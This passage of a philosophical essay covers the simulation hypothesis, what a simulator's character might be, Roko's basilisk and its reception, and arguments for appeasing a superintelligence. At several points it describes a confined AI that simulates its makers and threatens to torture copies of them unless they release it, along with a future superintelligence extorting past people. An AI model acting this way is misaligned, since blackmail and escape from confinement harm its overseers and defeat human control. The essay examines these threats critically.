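Another commenter, who found the hypothesis persuasive, replied that the simulator need only run brains in detail and could fake the rest. A trillion operations per second, or perhaps a hundred times that, might be enough to capture how a brain makes decisions. The simulator might even be able to simulate only the key decision-makers fully and everyone else roughly. But Bostrom's estimates for a whole brain start at a hundred trillion operations per second, the top of this range, and a program that only has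 to predict people's choices may not need to reproduce whatever makes them conscious. If only the key decision-makers are conscious, a conscious reader with no influence over AI has good evidence that she is not in this kind of simulation.

This is the most serious difficulty for the hypothesis, because the savings in computation that make it feasible also reduce the number of people it can apply to. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, reaches a similar view about the simulations that people may build. He gives about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. Even if the inhabitants of such simulations came to outnumber humans, he would expect most large social simulations to have no conscious inhabitants.

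Another reply draws on logical decision theories. Even a crude model of a person's reasoning depends on how she reasons, so her decisions influence what the simulator predicts, whether or not the model is conscious. This might give her a reason to care about such models, but it does not make her any more likely to be inside one.

The forecasting motive also doesn't reveal what kind of superintelligence is forecasting. As one commenter pointed out, well-meaning superintelligences that expand through space would want to know whom they would meet just as much as a paperclip maximizer would. Another suggested that a well-meaning simulator could fake most of the suffering, since the people who directly influence AI mostly have pleasant lives. So if a superintelligence is running our world to make forecasts, we would need further evidence to show that it is indifferent to us, and *Our Reality*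 offers suffering as that evidence.

### Suffering and the simulator's character

Turchin and colleagues argue that most benevolent superintelligences would refuse to simulate a history in which children die of cancer. Children do die of cancer in our history, so if anyone is simulating it, that simulator is not benevolent and is more or less indifferent to human suffering. They accept that ruling out benevolent simulators also makes it less likely that we are simulated at all, but they think the probability could fall by as little as from 99.999% to 99.9%.

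Those percentages correspond to a fall from about 100,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one to about 1,000. Removing 99% of simulated people hardly changes the conclusion. But if there were only ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, the same cut would reduce the chance of being simulated from 91% to 9%. So unless the number of simulations is enormous, suffering is as much a reason to doubt that we have a simulator as a reason to think badly of it.

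The blogger who writes as Philosophy Bear has suggested several reasons a decent simulator might create a world like ours. She might have received a limited computing budget for some scientific purpose, and would lose it if she simulated a paradise instead. If the lives she creates are worth living on the whole, perhaps because she provides an afterlife for people whose lives were not, it isn't obvious that she has wronged anyone. She might be trying to bring back everyone who ever lived. If her records were incomplete, she would have to run a vast number of versions of history to get a good likeness of each person. Or she might want to create as many different happy people as possible. Once she had created the kinds of people who grow up in utopias, she would create the kinds who grow up in worlds like ours, and give them a better life afterwards.

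There might also be less suffering than there appears to be. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent simulator could switch off people's experiences whenever pain became too intense, and leave them with false memories of it. One commenter on *Our Reality*, writing while in chronic pain, was as confident of the pain as of being conscious. Another replied that nobody else could simply accept this, since many apparent people are not conscious on the post's hypothesis. Both were right. Each person can rule out a painless world for herself, but can't use her own pain to work out how much there is altogether.

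To infer the simulator's character from suffering, we need to know how many worlds like ours each kind of simulator would run. The fact that an indifferent simulator would permit such worlds doesn't settle the question if benevolent ones would run far more of them. Turchin and colleagues guess at these numbers, but their guesses hardly support their own inference. They think a resurrection project, done correctly, might need only one simulation, whereas Philosophy Bear expects a vast number. But they also describe a benevolent superintelligence that simulates dangerous superintelligences, so that any real dangerous one would suspect it was in a test and be afraid to harm people. They estimate this might take trillions of simulations, which would presumably have to look like the real world, including its suffering, to be convincing.

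The same list includes a truly hostile simulator. A newly built AI, confined by its makers, might run many simulations of them so that they could not be sure whether they were the real ones, and then blackmail them. Turchin and colleagues guess that there are between ten and a few thousand of these simulations, against trillions for deterring dangerous machines. If those trillions contained conscious people, the guesses would make a benevolent simulator of that kind about a billion times as likely as the blackmailer, though nobody should take them literally. The simulations that Turchin and colleagues consider most probable are ones that need little computing power, made for science or entertainment and set near the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps along with resurrection projects, and none of these requires ill will towards us.

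Suffering is also poor evidence that a simulator is cruel. A simulator that valued our pain could have given us much more of it, and had no reason to allow us anaesthetics or music. The mix of good and bad we find fits a simulator that was not thinking about our welfare. It fits an unsimulated world just as well, since nobody would have chosen the mix.

Philosophy Bear also treats our own behaviour as evidence about our simulators. If they are our descendants, or machines that have inherited roughly our values, then how we would treat simulated people suggests how they treat us. An evidential decision theorist therefore has a reason to be kind to any simulated people she creates, since her kindness would be evidence that her own simulator is kind. This argument is weaker if our simulators are not human. Turchin and colleagues think they probably aren't, because any civilization in the universe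 could simulate creatures like us, including creatures that never existed outside a simulation.

### How the simulation might end

An indifferent simulator could still kill everyone by switching off the computer. Turchin and colleagues rank ten ways this might happen and think the most likely is that we use too much computing power. Their example is the bitcoin network, which in 2019 performed about 10^23 operations per second that a simulator could not easily approximate. But Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, so bitcoin would use about one part in ten billion billion of its capacity and would matter only to a simulator with little computing power to spare.

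The next item on the list is a simulation that ends shortly after we create a superintelligence. The superintelligence would run its own simulations, and the people or machines in those might run more, so the demand for computing power would grow explosively. The item after that is a simulation of a global catastrophe, which the simulator might have set up to learn, for example, how often a nuclear arms race destroys a civilization. The people in it would be in danger even if nobody switched the simulation off. The remaining causes are accumulated glitches, our discovering that we are simulated, the completion of the simulator's task, an accident such as a power failure, the end of a higher simulation that contains ours, the natural end of all activity, and some unknown threshold.

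The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that our decisions could be evidence about the second of these risks. If we programmed our ancestor simulations to stop before their inhabitants began running simulations, we would have reason to expect that our simulators had programmed ours the same way. Turchin and colleagues reply that this is much less worrying if our simulators are not human, because we would have less reason to expect them to decide as we do.

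Greene also warned against testing whether we are in a simulation, since a positive result might make the simulation useless to its owners. By 2019 researchers had run at least two such tests. In one, they looked for signs in cosmic rays that space is a grid. In the other, they compared errors in computer memory above and below ground, on the theory that radiation in base reality might cause errors in the simulator's hardware that we could detect. The errors became much rarer underground, so the radiation that causes them comes from our world rather than the simulator's.

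Merely believing that we are simulated is probably harmless. Turchin and colleagues think that philosophical speculation is too predictable to make a simulator shut us down. A commenter on *Our Reality* gave a better argument. Unsimulated people on the verge of creating a superintelligence will also wonder whether they are simulated, and some will believe it, so an accurate simulation has to include people with this belief. This would not protect us if we found undeniable proof that we are simulated, because unsimulated people could never find such proof. But the simulator could then rewind the simulation and correct the fault, which would take less work than starting again.

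People have discussed the simulation argument for more than twenty years and are still here. Turchin and colleagues regard this as only weak evidence that the simulator tolerates the discussion, because anyone whose simulation had ended would not be here to notice. Saad adds that the apparent absence of aliens should make us more worried about shutdown, because it suggests that few advanced civilizations have done whatever might trigger it. If many had done so and our universe had survived, we could be somewhat reassured.

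Turchin and colleagues expect a simulation like ours to last only tens or hundreds of years more. They rely partly on a version of the Doomsday argument that uses time instead of people. If the present is a random moment in the life of the simulation, there is an even chance that less time remains than has already passed. A simulation that started in 1900 would have an even chance of ending by about 2150, and one that started with the Big Bang would have an even chance of ending within nearly 14 billion years. Turchin and colleagues prefer the shorter periods because short simulations need less computation and so are probably more numerous, and because the history that matters for AI and other great risks fits into about 150 years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on when the simulation began, which nobody inside it can observe.

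### What a simulator would want from us

If a superintelligence runs our world to find out what we will build, it wants us to do whatever we would have done anyway. *Our Reality* predicts that it would use computing power to give us the same beliefs about simulation that unsimulated people have, because otherwise its results would not apply to those people. If we changed our behaviour to please it, we would spoil the experiment, unless unsimulated people would change theirs in the same way. It therefore has a reason not to tell us what it wants.

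One commenter dismissed the question as irrelevant to any decision, arguing that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as base reality, so people should follow roughly the same policy whether or not they are in one. Another argued that nobody would bother to simulate us unless our decisions matched decisions that affect real resources, so we should act as we would want people with that influence to act. A follower of a logical decision theory reasons the same way about her copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

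That is nearly right, but a simulation that will soon end does change some decisions. Suppose a person faces the same choice in base reality and in 1,000 simulations, all of which will end within fifty years. She can give up one unit of value now for a benefit in a century. If she does, all 1,001 versions of her lose a unit, but only the world in base reality lasts long enough to benefit. The benefit must therefore exceed 1,001 units to be worthwhile, whereas without the simulations it would only have to exceed one. Relieving somebody's pain today, by contrast, is worth as much in a simulation as outside it. Saad concludes more generally that the risk of shutdown weakens the case for working on the very long-term future, whether or not anyone can reduce that risk. This gives people a reason to focus more on those alive now, but doing so doesn't benefit the simulator.

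To avoid being shut down, we would need to know which kind of simulator we have. Prinz's simulators destroy us if we come close to building a superintelligence, so we should stay well away. In *Our Reality*, the simulation also ends if we make sure that we never build one. The safest course might be to neither build a superintelligence nor rule it out. A commenter suggested that pausing AI for a limited time would keep the simulator waiting, though a simulator with a limited budget might not wait. A commenter who took the hypothesis seriously thought that all that matters is what conclusions we would like our simulators to reach, but admitted to not knowing what to hope for if the simulators are aliens.

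A hostile simulator would not be interested in our obedience either. If it feared us, it could delete us, and if it enjoyed our pain, it could cause it without our cooperation. Threats are useful to an agent that wants something it cannot take. The confined AI that blackmails its makers is such an agent, because it needs them to let it out. But to get their help it has to tell them what it wants, and we have received no such demand.

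Our conduct would matter a great deal under one suggestion in the discussion of *Our Reality*. Powerful beings might simulate us to see whether we are kind to creatures weaker than ourselves, and reward us if we are. They would do this so that their own more powerful adversaries would wonder whether they too were being tested, and so treat the simulators kindly. The simulators would pay attention to us and want ordinary decency from us, but they would not be hostile. Appeasing the paperclip maximizer is much less promising. Miller and Turchin appealed to their usefulness in a letter to it, but a reply beneath the letter describes it as running trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignoring almost all the details.

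## Roko's basilisk: a threat from a superintelligence not yet built

In July 2010, a man writing as Roko described how an agent could threaten people without contacting them, because they could work out its demand for themselves. He posted the idea on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko was then an intern at Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which wanted to ensure that any superintelligence people built would have good aims.

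The post was mainly about charity. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki (a website whose editors criticise beliefs they consider irrational), reports that Roko had written the day before about donors who felt they should give the Institute everything they could. Some had partners who had threatened to leave them for giving away too much. In the new post, he proposed a cheap way for such donors to do their duty, and mentioned the superintelligence's threat as another reason to want one.

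### The argument

Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Roko asked how such a machine would treat people who could have helped to create it. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. People may succeed in building a superintelligence that pursues humanity's idealised values.
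2. By those values, it is better for the superintelligence to exist sooner and more certainly, because it would save lives and protect humanity from extinction.
3. People can help to bring this about by giving money to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future.
4. The superintelligence follows a logical decision theory, so it can treat a policy of punishment as something that earlier people's predictions depend on.
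5. Some people can predict that policy, and would give more to avoid being punished.
6. Humanity's idealised values permit an injustice to a few people if it does enough good for others.
7. The superintelligence will therefore punish people who knew about existential risk and gave too little.

Roko presented the conclusion as an "ominous possibility" in which anyone who gave less than all of their disposable income might be punished. The future could be delightful for people who had ignored the problem and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. People who had thought about Roko's argument would be in the most danger, while those who had never heard of existential risk would be safe because a threat they could not foresee could not change what they did.

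He admitted that this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian would commit this kind of injustice. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. More than 150,000 people die every day. If the superintelligence could prevent those deaths, and the prospect of punishment brought it into existence one day sooner, the threat would save more than 150,000 lives, though it might endanger a thousand donors. Whether a utilitarian would think the threat worth making depends on how bad the punishment is, since a long enough torment might count as worse than a great many deaths.

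Yudkowsky rejected the premise that a superintelligence with human values would torture people for failing to help create it. He put the probability at about zero, and said that he would build a different machine if he expected a design to do this. But the argument does not need a benevolent superintelligence. A paperclip maximizer would also gain by existing sooner, since it would have longer to make paperclips. Roko chose a benevolent one because that was what his readers were trying to build.

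### Alice and Bob

An example with two agents illustrates the premise that a superintelligence can influence people who lived before it. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that nobody has run yet. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that someone will run it one day. According to the code, Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Bob can't send her a message, but she already knows how he will respond to her choice, so she seems to have as much reason to pay as if he were standing in front of her.

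Suppose Alice's money is worth 100 to Bob and punishing her would cost him 1. If he follows causal decision theory and finds, once he is running, that she left him nothing, he won't punish her, because doing so would cost him 1 and gain him nothing. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he takes into account that Alice's prediction depends on his policy. If his policy is to punish her for not paying, and she responds by paying, he gains 100 and never has to punish her. If he would never punish her, he gets nothing. So he adopts the policy of punishing. The same reasoning lets two copies of an agent cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it seems to let one agent extort money from another. The threat works only if Alice gives in when she expects punishment, and she may have good reasons to refuse.

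Roko's donors were much less able than Alice to make predictions. They had no source code to read and could not be certain that anyone would ever build the superintelligence. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor slightly better than a coin flip would be enough to justify taking one box, but there the more powerful mind predicts the weaker one. Roko needed people to predict a superintelligence, which RationalWiki compares to an ant trying to model a human.

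### What Roko wanted people to do

Roko intended this as an objection to Yudkowsky's plan. He said in the comments that the Institute should replace coherent extrapolated volition with an aim that could not lead a superintelligence to threaten the people trying to reduce existential risk. When another user said that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the Institute's gates rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

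Roko also suggested a form of appeasement to donors who were already worried. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a donor who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch. If she commits to giving all her winnings to the cause, he thought, some version of her will give a fortune and she will have kept her side of the bargain. Somebody asked whether he was doing this, and he answered "sure".

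The trick is less generous than it sounds because the branches in which the donor wins should count only in proportion to her ordinary chance of winning. A one-dollar ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning five million dollars produces an average gift of 50 cents. She would do twice as much good by giving the dollar directly, and a superintelligence capable of making the threat would presumably recognize this.

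Retellings that turned Roko's argument into a call for appeasement replaced the lottery ticket with helping to build the machine. Some also make the machine evil, which changes the point of the story. Roko was warning people who trusted a particular design that a machine built that way might harm them, whereas the danger of deliberately building an evil superintelligence is obvious without his argument.

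### You might be one of the copies

The superintelligence might arrive long after the people it wanted to punish had died. Roko suggested that it could simulate them to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations for it to influence the originals. RationalWiki's editors answer that this is pointless unless people regard a simulated copy as themselves. Yudkowsky does, but the editors argue that someone who does not can ignore the threat, because they will never feel the copy's pain.

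That answer overlooks the fact that people can care about someone else's suffering. It also assumes that the person deciding knows she is the original. In February 2010, five months before Roko's post, Stuart Armstrong published a story on LessWrong about a guard who does not know whether he is the original. The confined AI he guards, which is like the blackmailer that Turchin and colleagues describe, threatens to torture copies of him unless he lets it out.

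Roko did not use Armstrong's idea, but it makes his threat much more immediate. Suppose the superintelligence runs copies of you as you are at this moment, reading about it and deciding whether to help. If you are one of them, the superintelligence already exists, is running your world, and can hurt you directly, like any other simulator. So even a causal decision theorist who thinks she may be a copy has a reason to do as it wants, whether or not she believes a copy is the same person as the original. If she is a copy, her money can't help create the superintelligence, but paying might save her from punishment.

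Unlike Armstrong's confined AI, the superintelligence still needs an unusual reason to behave like this, because punishing copies cannot change what the originals did.

How likely is it that you are a copy? Suppose there is a 1% chance that a superintelligence of this kind will ever exist, and that if it does, it will run 999 copies of your present moment. There would then be 1,000 people in your situation, counting the original. As in the earlier example of a world full of simulated people, the answer depends on which rule for self-locating belief you use. Under self-sampling, with a reference class that contains only people in your exact situation, the number of copies does not make the superintelligence any more likely to exist:

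P(you are a copy) = 0.01 × 999/1,000 = 0.00999, or about 1%

Under self-indication, a world with 1,000 people in your situation gets 1,000 times as much weight as a world with one:

P(you are a copy) = (0.01 × 999) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 9.99/10.99, or about 91%

The reference class can matter as much as the rule. Suppose the class contains everyone who ever lives, there are 100 billion unsimulated people, and the superintelligence makes 999 copies of you and none of anyone else. If it never exists, one person in 100 billion has your present experience. If it does exist, about a thousand in 100 billion do, so your experience is strong evidence that it exists, and self-sampling also gives about 91%. But if the superintelligence makes 999 copies of everybody, the proportion is one in 100 billion either way, and self-sampling gives 1% again.

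The initial 1% in both calculations is the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence that runs these copies, that the copies are conscious, and that none of them can tell she is a copy. If the chance of building the superintelligence is 1%, but only one in ten such machines would make the copies, the initial figure falls to 0.1%. The chance that you are a copy is then about 0.1% under the narrow version of self-sampling and 50% under self-indication. Making the copies might also be very difficult because, as RationalWiki's editors point out, much of the information about a person who died long ago no longer exists.

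The calculations also leave out anyone else who might simulate you. A historian or a forecaster could simulate the same moment of your life without punishing you, and each copy they ran would make it less likely that a copy like you was run by the punisher.

Someone who accepts self-indication is especially easy to frighten, because the superintelligence can raise her estimate that she is a copy by running more copies. Going from 999 copies to 999,999 raises it from 91% to 99.99%. For someone who uses the narrow version of self-sampling, the estimate never goes above 1%.

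If the superintelligence punishes disobedient copies immediately, however, she can find out whether she is a copy by refusing. If she isn't punished, she must be the original, and the chance that the superintelligence will ever exist falls back to 1%, just as finding yourself in room 1 restores even odds in the coin-toss example. The superintelligence could prevent this by waiting until the end of each copy's life to punish it, but it would then have to simulate all those lives.

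### Deletion and ban

Yudkowsky replied to the post within hours. He called Roko an idiot and wrote in capital letters that thinking in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail you is the only thing that could give them a motive to do it. He doubted that anyone knew enough detail to be in danger. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences that motive. He then deleted the whole discussion and wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

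Many people concluded that Yudkowsky thought Roko was right. In 2014 he said he had never thought so. He had been shocked that someone who thought an idea would get people tortured would publish it on the internet. He thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but worried that somebody might find a variant that worked, and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading such ideas. His original comment partly supports this account, since in it he doubted that anybody was in danger. But he also wrote that Roko might have given superintelligences more reason to do terrible things, so readers had some grounds to think he was alarmed.

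The early evidence of harm was thin. Roko had reported that one anonymous person at the Institute was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. *Slate*'s 2014 account, which the critical blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes, referred instead to several LessWrong users. Yudkowsky's notice had also mentioned more than one reader, so *Slate* may not have invented the plural, but nobody published a count.

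Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. He came back briefly a few months later, said he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he had in mind at about one in 500. If there is a one in 500 chance that the superintelligence exists and runs 999 copies of you, the chance that you are a copy is 0.2% under the narrow version of self-sampling and about 67% under self-indication.

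The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators also removed later discussions, although these were largely arguments against the threat. Frightened people therefore had trouble finding reasons not to be afraid, and some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help. The editors responded with an article that includes advice for anxious readers, such as talking to a therapist and spending time with people who have never heard of the basilisk.

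One user protested against the ban by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time he saw the moderators censor a post, for example by emailing bloggers who might help get a harmful regulation passed. According to RationalWiki, people on LessWrong took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

One user compared the deleted post to "BLIT", a short story by David Langford in which an image kills anyone who looks at it. Langford called such an image a basilisk, after the legendary reptile with a deadly glance. Another user was the first to write of "Roko's basilisk", in early 2011.

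### How many people believed it?

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that people on LessWrong really believed in an idea so horrible that the site's leaders had to censor it. RationalWiki was the main source of information about the episode for several years, partly because people on LessWrong were not allowed to explain what they thought. In July 2014, David Auerbach's *Slate* article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" brought the story to a much larger audience. Auerbach asserted that at least some LessWrong members accepted every belief needed to make the basilisk dangerous. The main evidence for such claims was that Yudkowsky had banned the subject.

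Most people who discussed Roko's argument on LessWrong in 2010 rejected it, generally because they saw no reason for the superintelligence to carry out the punishment once it existed. But according to RationalWiki, some commenters were frightened enough to complain that reading the post had put them in greater danger. Gwern Branwen, a prolific member of the forum, later said that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

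In the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, 1,469 people answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 72% said no, 23% said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% (75 people) simply said yes. Eight of those 75 had also said that they did not know what the argument was. It isn't clear what the others were agreeing with, since Roko's conclusion was that nobody should build the machine.

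About a fifth of respondents said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of these added that they worried about everything. Of the 804 people who answered a separate question about the longest time they had spent worrying by giving a length of time, 711 chose an hour or less, and 13 chose a month or more. RationalWiki calls this evidence of lasting concern, while acknowledging that the respondents selected themselves. People who had left the community because the idea upset them might not have taken the survey. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the story that LessWrong as a whole lived in fear.

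The survey also bears on Roko's premise that the prospect of punishment would make people give more. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and so were people who had worried about it. But people who worry about dangerous AI in general are more likely both to worry about the basilisk and to donate, so the figures don't show that fear of punishment caused any of the donations. Those who thought the argument correct had given about $6,600 altogether, or about 5% of the total, which roughly matched their 5% share of respondents.

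A minority continued to take the idea seriously. According to RationalWiki, Michael Anissimov, who had worked for the Institute, said in 2013 that people were foolish to dismiss it. In the forum post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a user who had asked LessWrong for counterarguments reported an apparent consensus that nobody could extort anything from humans this way, but found the reasons for it inconclusive.

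### A religious idea among atheists

The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which people who may not consider themselves religious have commitments that take a religious form. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the best-known of the older arguments that the basilisk resembles. The people who discussed the basilisk wanted to perfect human reasoning and saw religion as the opposite of that, yet they were considering a powerful being that would judge them after death for what they had believed and given.

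Singler's sources include an archived copy of Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments, Reddit threads, blogs and press articles. They are good evidence of how people talked about the basilisk, but much weaker evidence of how many believed in it, since people who were unmoved had little reason to write anything. Many participants also learned about the episode from retellings, so some of the religious language may have come from outside the community, particularly from RationalWiki, whose editors suggest reading "God" for "artificial intelligence".

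Singler is interested in the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with aims of its own. Roko, like Chalmers, used "Singularity" for an event, and he called the resulting superintelligence a "singleton". This difference doesn't affect her comparison much, because his singleton has aims and passes judgment. The comparison doesn't show whether his argument is sound, since a prediction about what a machine would do could be true even if it resembled a doctrine about hell.

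### The basilisk in the news

In 2025 the basilisk appeared in reports about a group that others called the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota. Al-Sibai's *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* relays a *New York Times* article about LaSota, whose followers allegedly killed a US Border Patrol agent. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) lists the basilisk among the ideas that Evan Ratliff had to explain when he reported on the group for *Wired*.

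The *Times* described LaSota as preoccupied with the basilisk and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's argument, in which a well-meaning superintelligence punishes people for doing too little to save the world. The blog is good evidence that the idea of punishment by future machines mattered to LaSota, but it isn't evidence that the idea led anyone to commit a crime.

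By September 2026, journalists were using the basilisk to explain the beliefs of the AI industry. An essay in The Contrarian described it as an argument that everyone should help to create a "future evil AI" because its first targets will be those who didn't. The essay mainly objects that talk about what a superintelligence might decide distracts people from the choices AI companies are making now. The idea that a future machine already controls us would imply that nobody in the present is responsible for building it.

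Defector published a similar essay after two Anthropic engineers, one of whom had resigned, warned that AI might kill everyone within a decade. The essayist argued that most people in the industry who issue such warnings want the public to accept AI as inevitable, and that the basilisk argument relies on the same trick. It presents the future as settled, so people think only about adapting to it and forget that they could refuse to build the AI.

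Neither essay identifies anyone who builds AI out of fear of the basilisk. The engineers Defector criticises feared a machine that kills everybody, and helping to build that machine would not save them from it. But the essayist is right that the usual retelling depends on the superintelligence being inevitable, since someone who could prevent it from existing would not need to please it. Roko had drawn much the same conclusion in 2010, when he sided with the mob.

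## The case for appeasing such a superintelligence

If people can't prevent a superintelligence from existing, because it already runs their world or others will build it anyway, they must still decide how to treat it. The case for appeasing it resembles the case for insurance. A homeowner insures against fire without believing her house will burn down. She only has to think that a fire is possible, that it would cost her far more than the premium, and that the insurer would pay.

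A defender of appeasement can say much the same about a superintelligence. Bostrom once put the chance that we are simulated at about 20%, and Chalmers puts it at 25% or more. Whoever runs a simulation could harm the people inside it more than any fire could. Some of the conduct that a simulator might reward, such as honesty or kindness, takes little effort and is worthwhile anyway, so a person who behaves this way loses almost nothing if there is no simulator. It is harder to show that complying would help, and the serious versions of the argument differ mainly in their reasons for thinking it would.

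### Pascal's payoffs and the superintelligence's

Writers from Plato to Ghazali had made similar arguments before Pascal, but he set out the choice explicitly in terms of chances and payoffs. Ian Hacking, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". The middle column below gives the payoffs from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, in utiles (units of utility). The right-hand column uses the invented figures from the earlier example, in which complying with a superintelligence is a loss of 10 and being punished is a loss of 1,000.

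| | Pascal's wager | Bet on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It exists, and you believe or comply | Infinite reward | −10 |
| It exists, and you don't | Infinite punishment | −1,000 |
| It doesn't exist, and you believe or comply | 250 utiles | −10 |
| It doesn't exist, and you don't | 200 utiles | 0 |

In Pascal's column, belief is better whether or not God exists, since 250 is more than 200. This holds whatever the probability that God exists. If the believer's life on Earth were worse than the nonbeliever's, the case for belief would depend on the infinite reward.

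Complying with a superintelligence is a waste if none exists. As before, a person should comply if p, the chance that a superintelligence exists and will punish her only if she refuses, is above 1%. If it would also give her 4,000 for complying, the threshold falls to 10/5,000, or 0.2%. And if it wants something that she would benefit from doing anyway, she gains from complying instead of losing 10, so complying is better in every case, as belief is in Pascal's column.

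Defenders of the second bet can count its finite stakes as an advantage. The wager's infinite payoffs simplify its arithmetic but can give different options the same expected value. If heaven is infinitely good and missing it is only finitely bad, a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected reward as one who simply believes, because half of infinity is still infinity. Expected reward therefore gives her no reason to prefer believing to tossing the coin. With the superintelligence's payoffs and a p of 5%, complying is worth −10, tossing a coin −30, and refusing −50, so complying is the best option.

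Infinite losses can also cancel out. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben asks whether people should create advanced AI, given that it might destroy humanity. He treats extinction as an infinite loss, but points out that humanity might also die out without an AI that could have saved it. If both risks are plausible, the infinite losses cancel, and he decides by comparing the ordinary benefits. Finite losses would cancel only if they were equally large and equally likely.

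The stakes are finite only if the superintelligence is finite. Bostrom says that simulators would be subject to the laws of nature at their own level of reality, would not be strictly all-knowing or all-powerful, and might well be finite. But he leaves open whether base reality allows infinite computation, and a simulator with unlimited computing power could punish somebody forever. Even a finite punishment could be so large that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, which is the problem in Pascal's mugging.

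Defenders can also say that the second bet requires conduct instead of belief. Two of the standard objections that Leben lists are that people can't make themselves believe something because it would benefit them, and that there is something morally wrong with believing in God for personal gain. Hasan observes in *When Is Pascal-Wager-esque Reasoning Sound?* that people can act as if something is true but can't believe it on demand. Roko's superintelligence wanted donations, which are worth the same whether or not the donor believes.

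This answers the psychological objection unless the superintelligence also cares about motives. A simulator could check motives because, as Bostrom notes, it would have easy access to the mental states of the people it simulates. The moral objection still applies, but to a different act. A superintelligence might demand that people harm others, and obeying would then be worse than praying insincerely.

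The last difference is that physics seems to permit a superintelligence, whereas God is supposed to stand outside nature. Someone who rejects everything supernatural might give God no chance of existing, and then even an infinite reward is worth nothing to her. That reason doesn't apply to a simulator. A lifelong atheist once told Bostrom that the simulation argument was the best argument for God's existence he had ever heard, and immediately became an agnostic. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), by a religious writer, argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that a superhuman intelligence already exists.

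The resemblance to God has limits. Steinhart's *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument* (2010) uses Bostrom's argument to develop new versions of two traditional arguments for God's existence, one from the existence of the world and one from its apparent design. But he finds the simulation argument more compatible with Neoplatonism, an ancient philosophy in which everything comes from a single source through a series of levels, than with belief in a personal God.

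Physics may support the claim that somebody could simulate us, but we can't infer from it what they would want. Religious traditions at least claim to know what God wants. A bet on a simulator is therefore easier to defend than a bet on God against doubts that the being exists, but it offers less guidance on how to please the being. It also remains open to the many-gods objection.

### Simulators who may have simulators

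Near the end of his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that simulators might reward or punish people according to moral standards, and that an afterlife would be a real possibility. In the FAQ, he explains that a person who died in one simulation could continue in another, or at a different level of reality. He thinks it a little more credible that simulators would reward good conduct, since they might descend from humans with moral standards like ours.

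The paper adds that the simulators can't be sure that they aren't simulated themselves. Even a civilization in base reality, which nobody simulates, can't rule this out, so it has a selfish reason to behave well. The people it simulates then have more reason to expect that their simulators care about good behaviour, and any people they simulate have even more. Bostrom calls this a virtuous circle, which might give everyone at every level an interest in acting morally.

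Here is an example of how the circle could work, using invented numbers. Suppose a simulator thinks there is a 20% chance that she is simulated. Treating her own simulated people well would lower her utility by 10, and a reward from her simulator would raise it by 1,000. If a fraction r of simulators reward good treatment, her expected reward for treating her people well is 0.2 × r × 1,000, which exceeds the loss when r is above 5%. If r is 10%, the expected reward is 20, so more simulators treat their people well, and r rises if they also reward others for doing so. If r is 1%, the expected reward is only 2, so selfish simulators don't treat their people well, and r falls.

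So the circle might sustain a custom of rewarding good conduct, but something else would have to start it. Kindness alone also wouldn't maintain the circle, because a simulator who gives everybody a pleasant afterlife gives them no incentive to be kind. She would have to make their treatment depend on their conduct, which is more trouble and may seem less kind.

Still, this is the easiest version of the bet to accept because following it means acting with ordinary decency. It also gives a hostile superintelligence a reason to show restraint, if it can't rule out that it is being simulated itself.

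### How to please an audience

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) guesses at simulators' motives from the reasons people make simulations now. He thinks some simulations of history would be for research, but perhaps the vast majority would be for entertainment.

His main example is a party on the eve of the millennium, simulated for one night so that a visitor from the future can attend. The simulation includes the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the visitor goes for a walk, the people at the party might vanish and people in the street might take their place. Anyone who knew she was one of the simulated guests should try to stop people from leaving and make sure everybody has a good time, and she would have no need to save for retirement.

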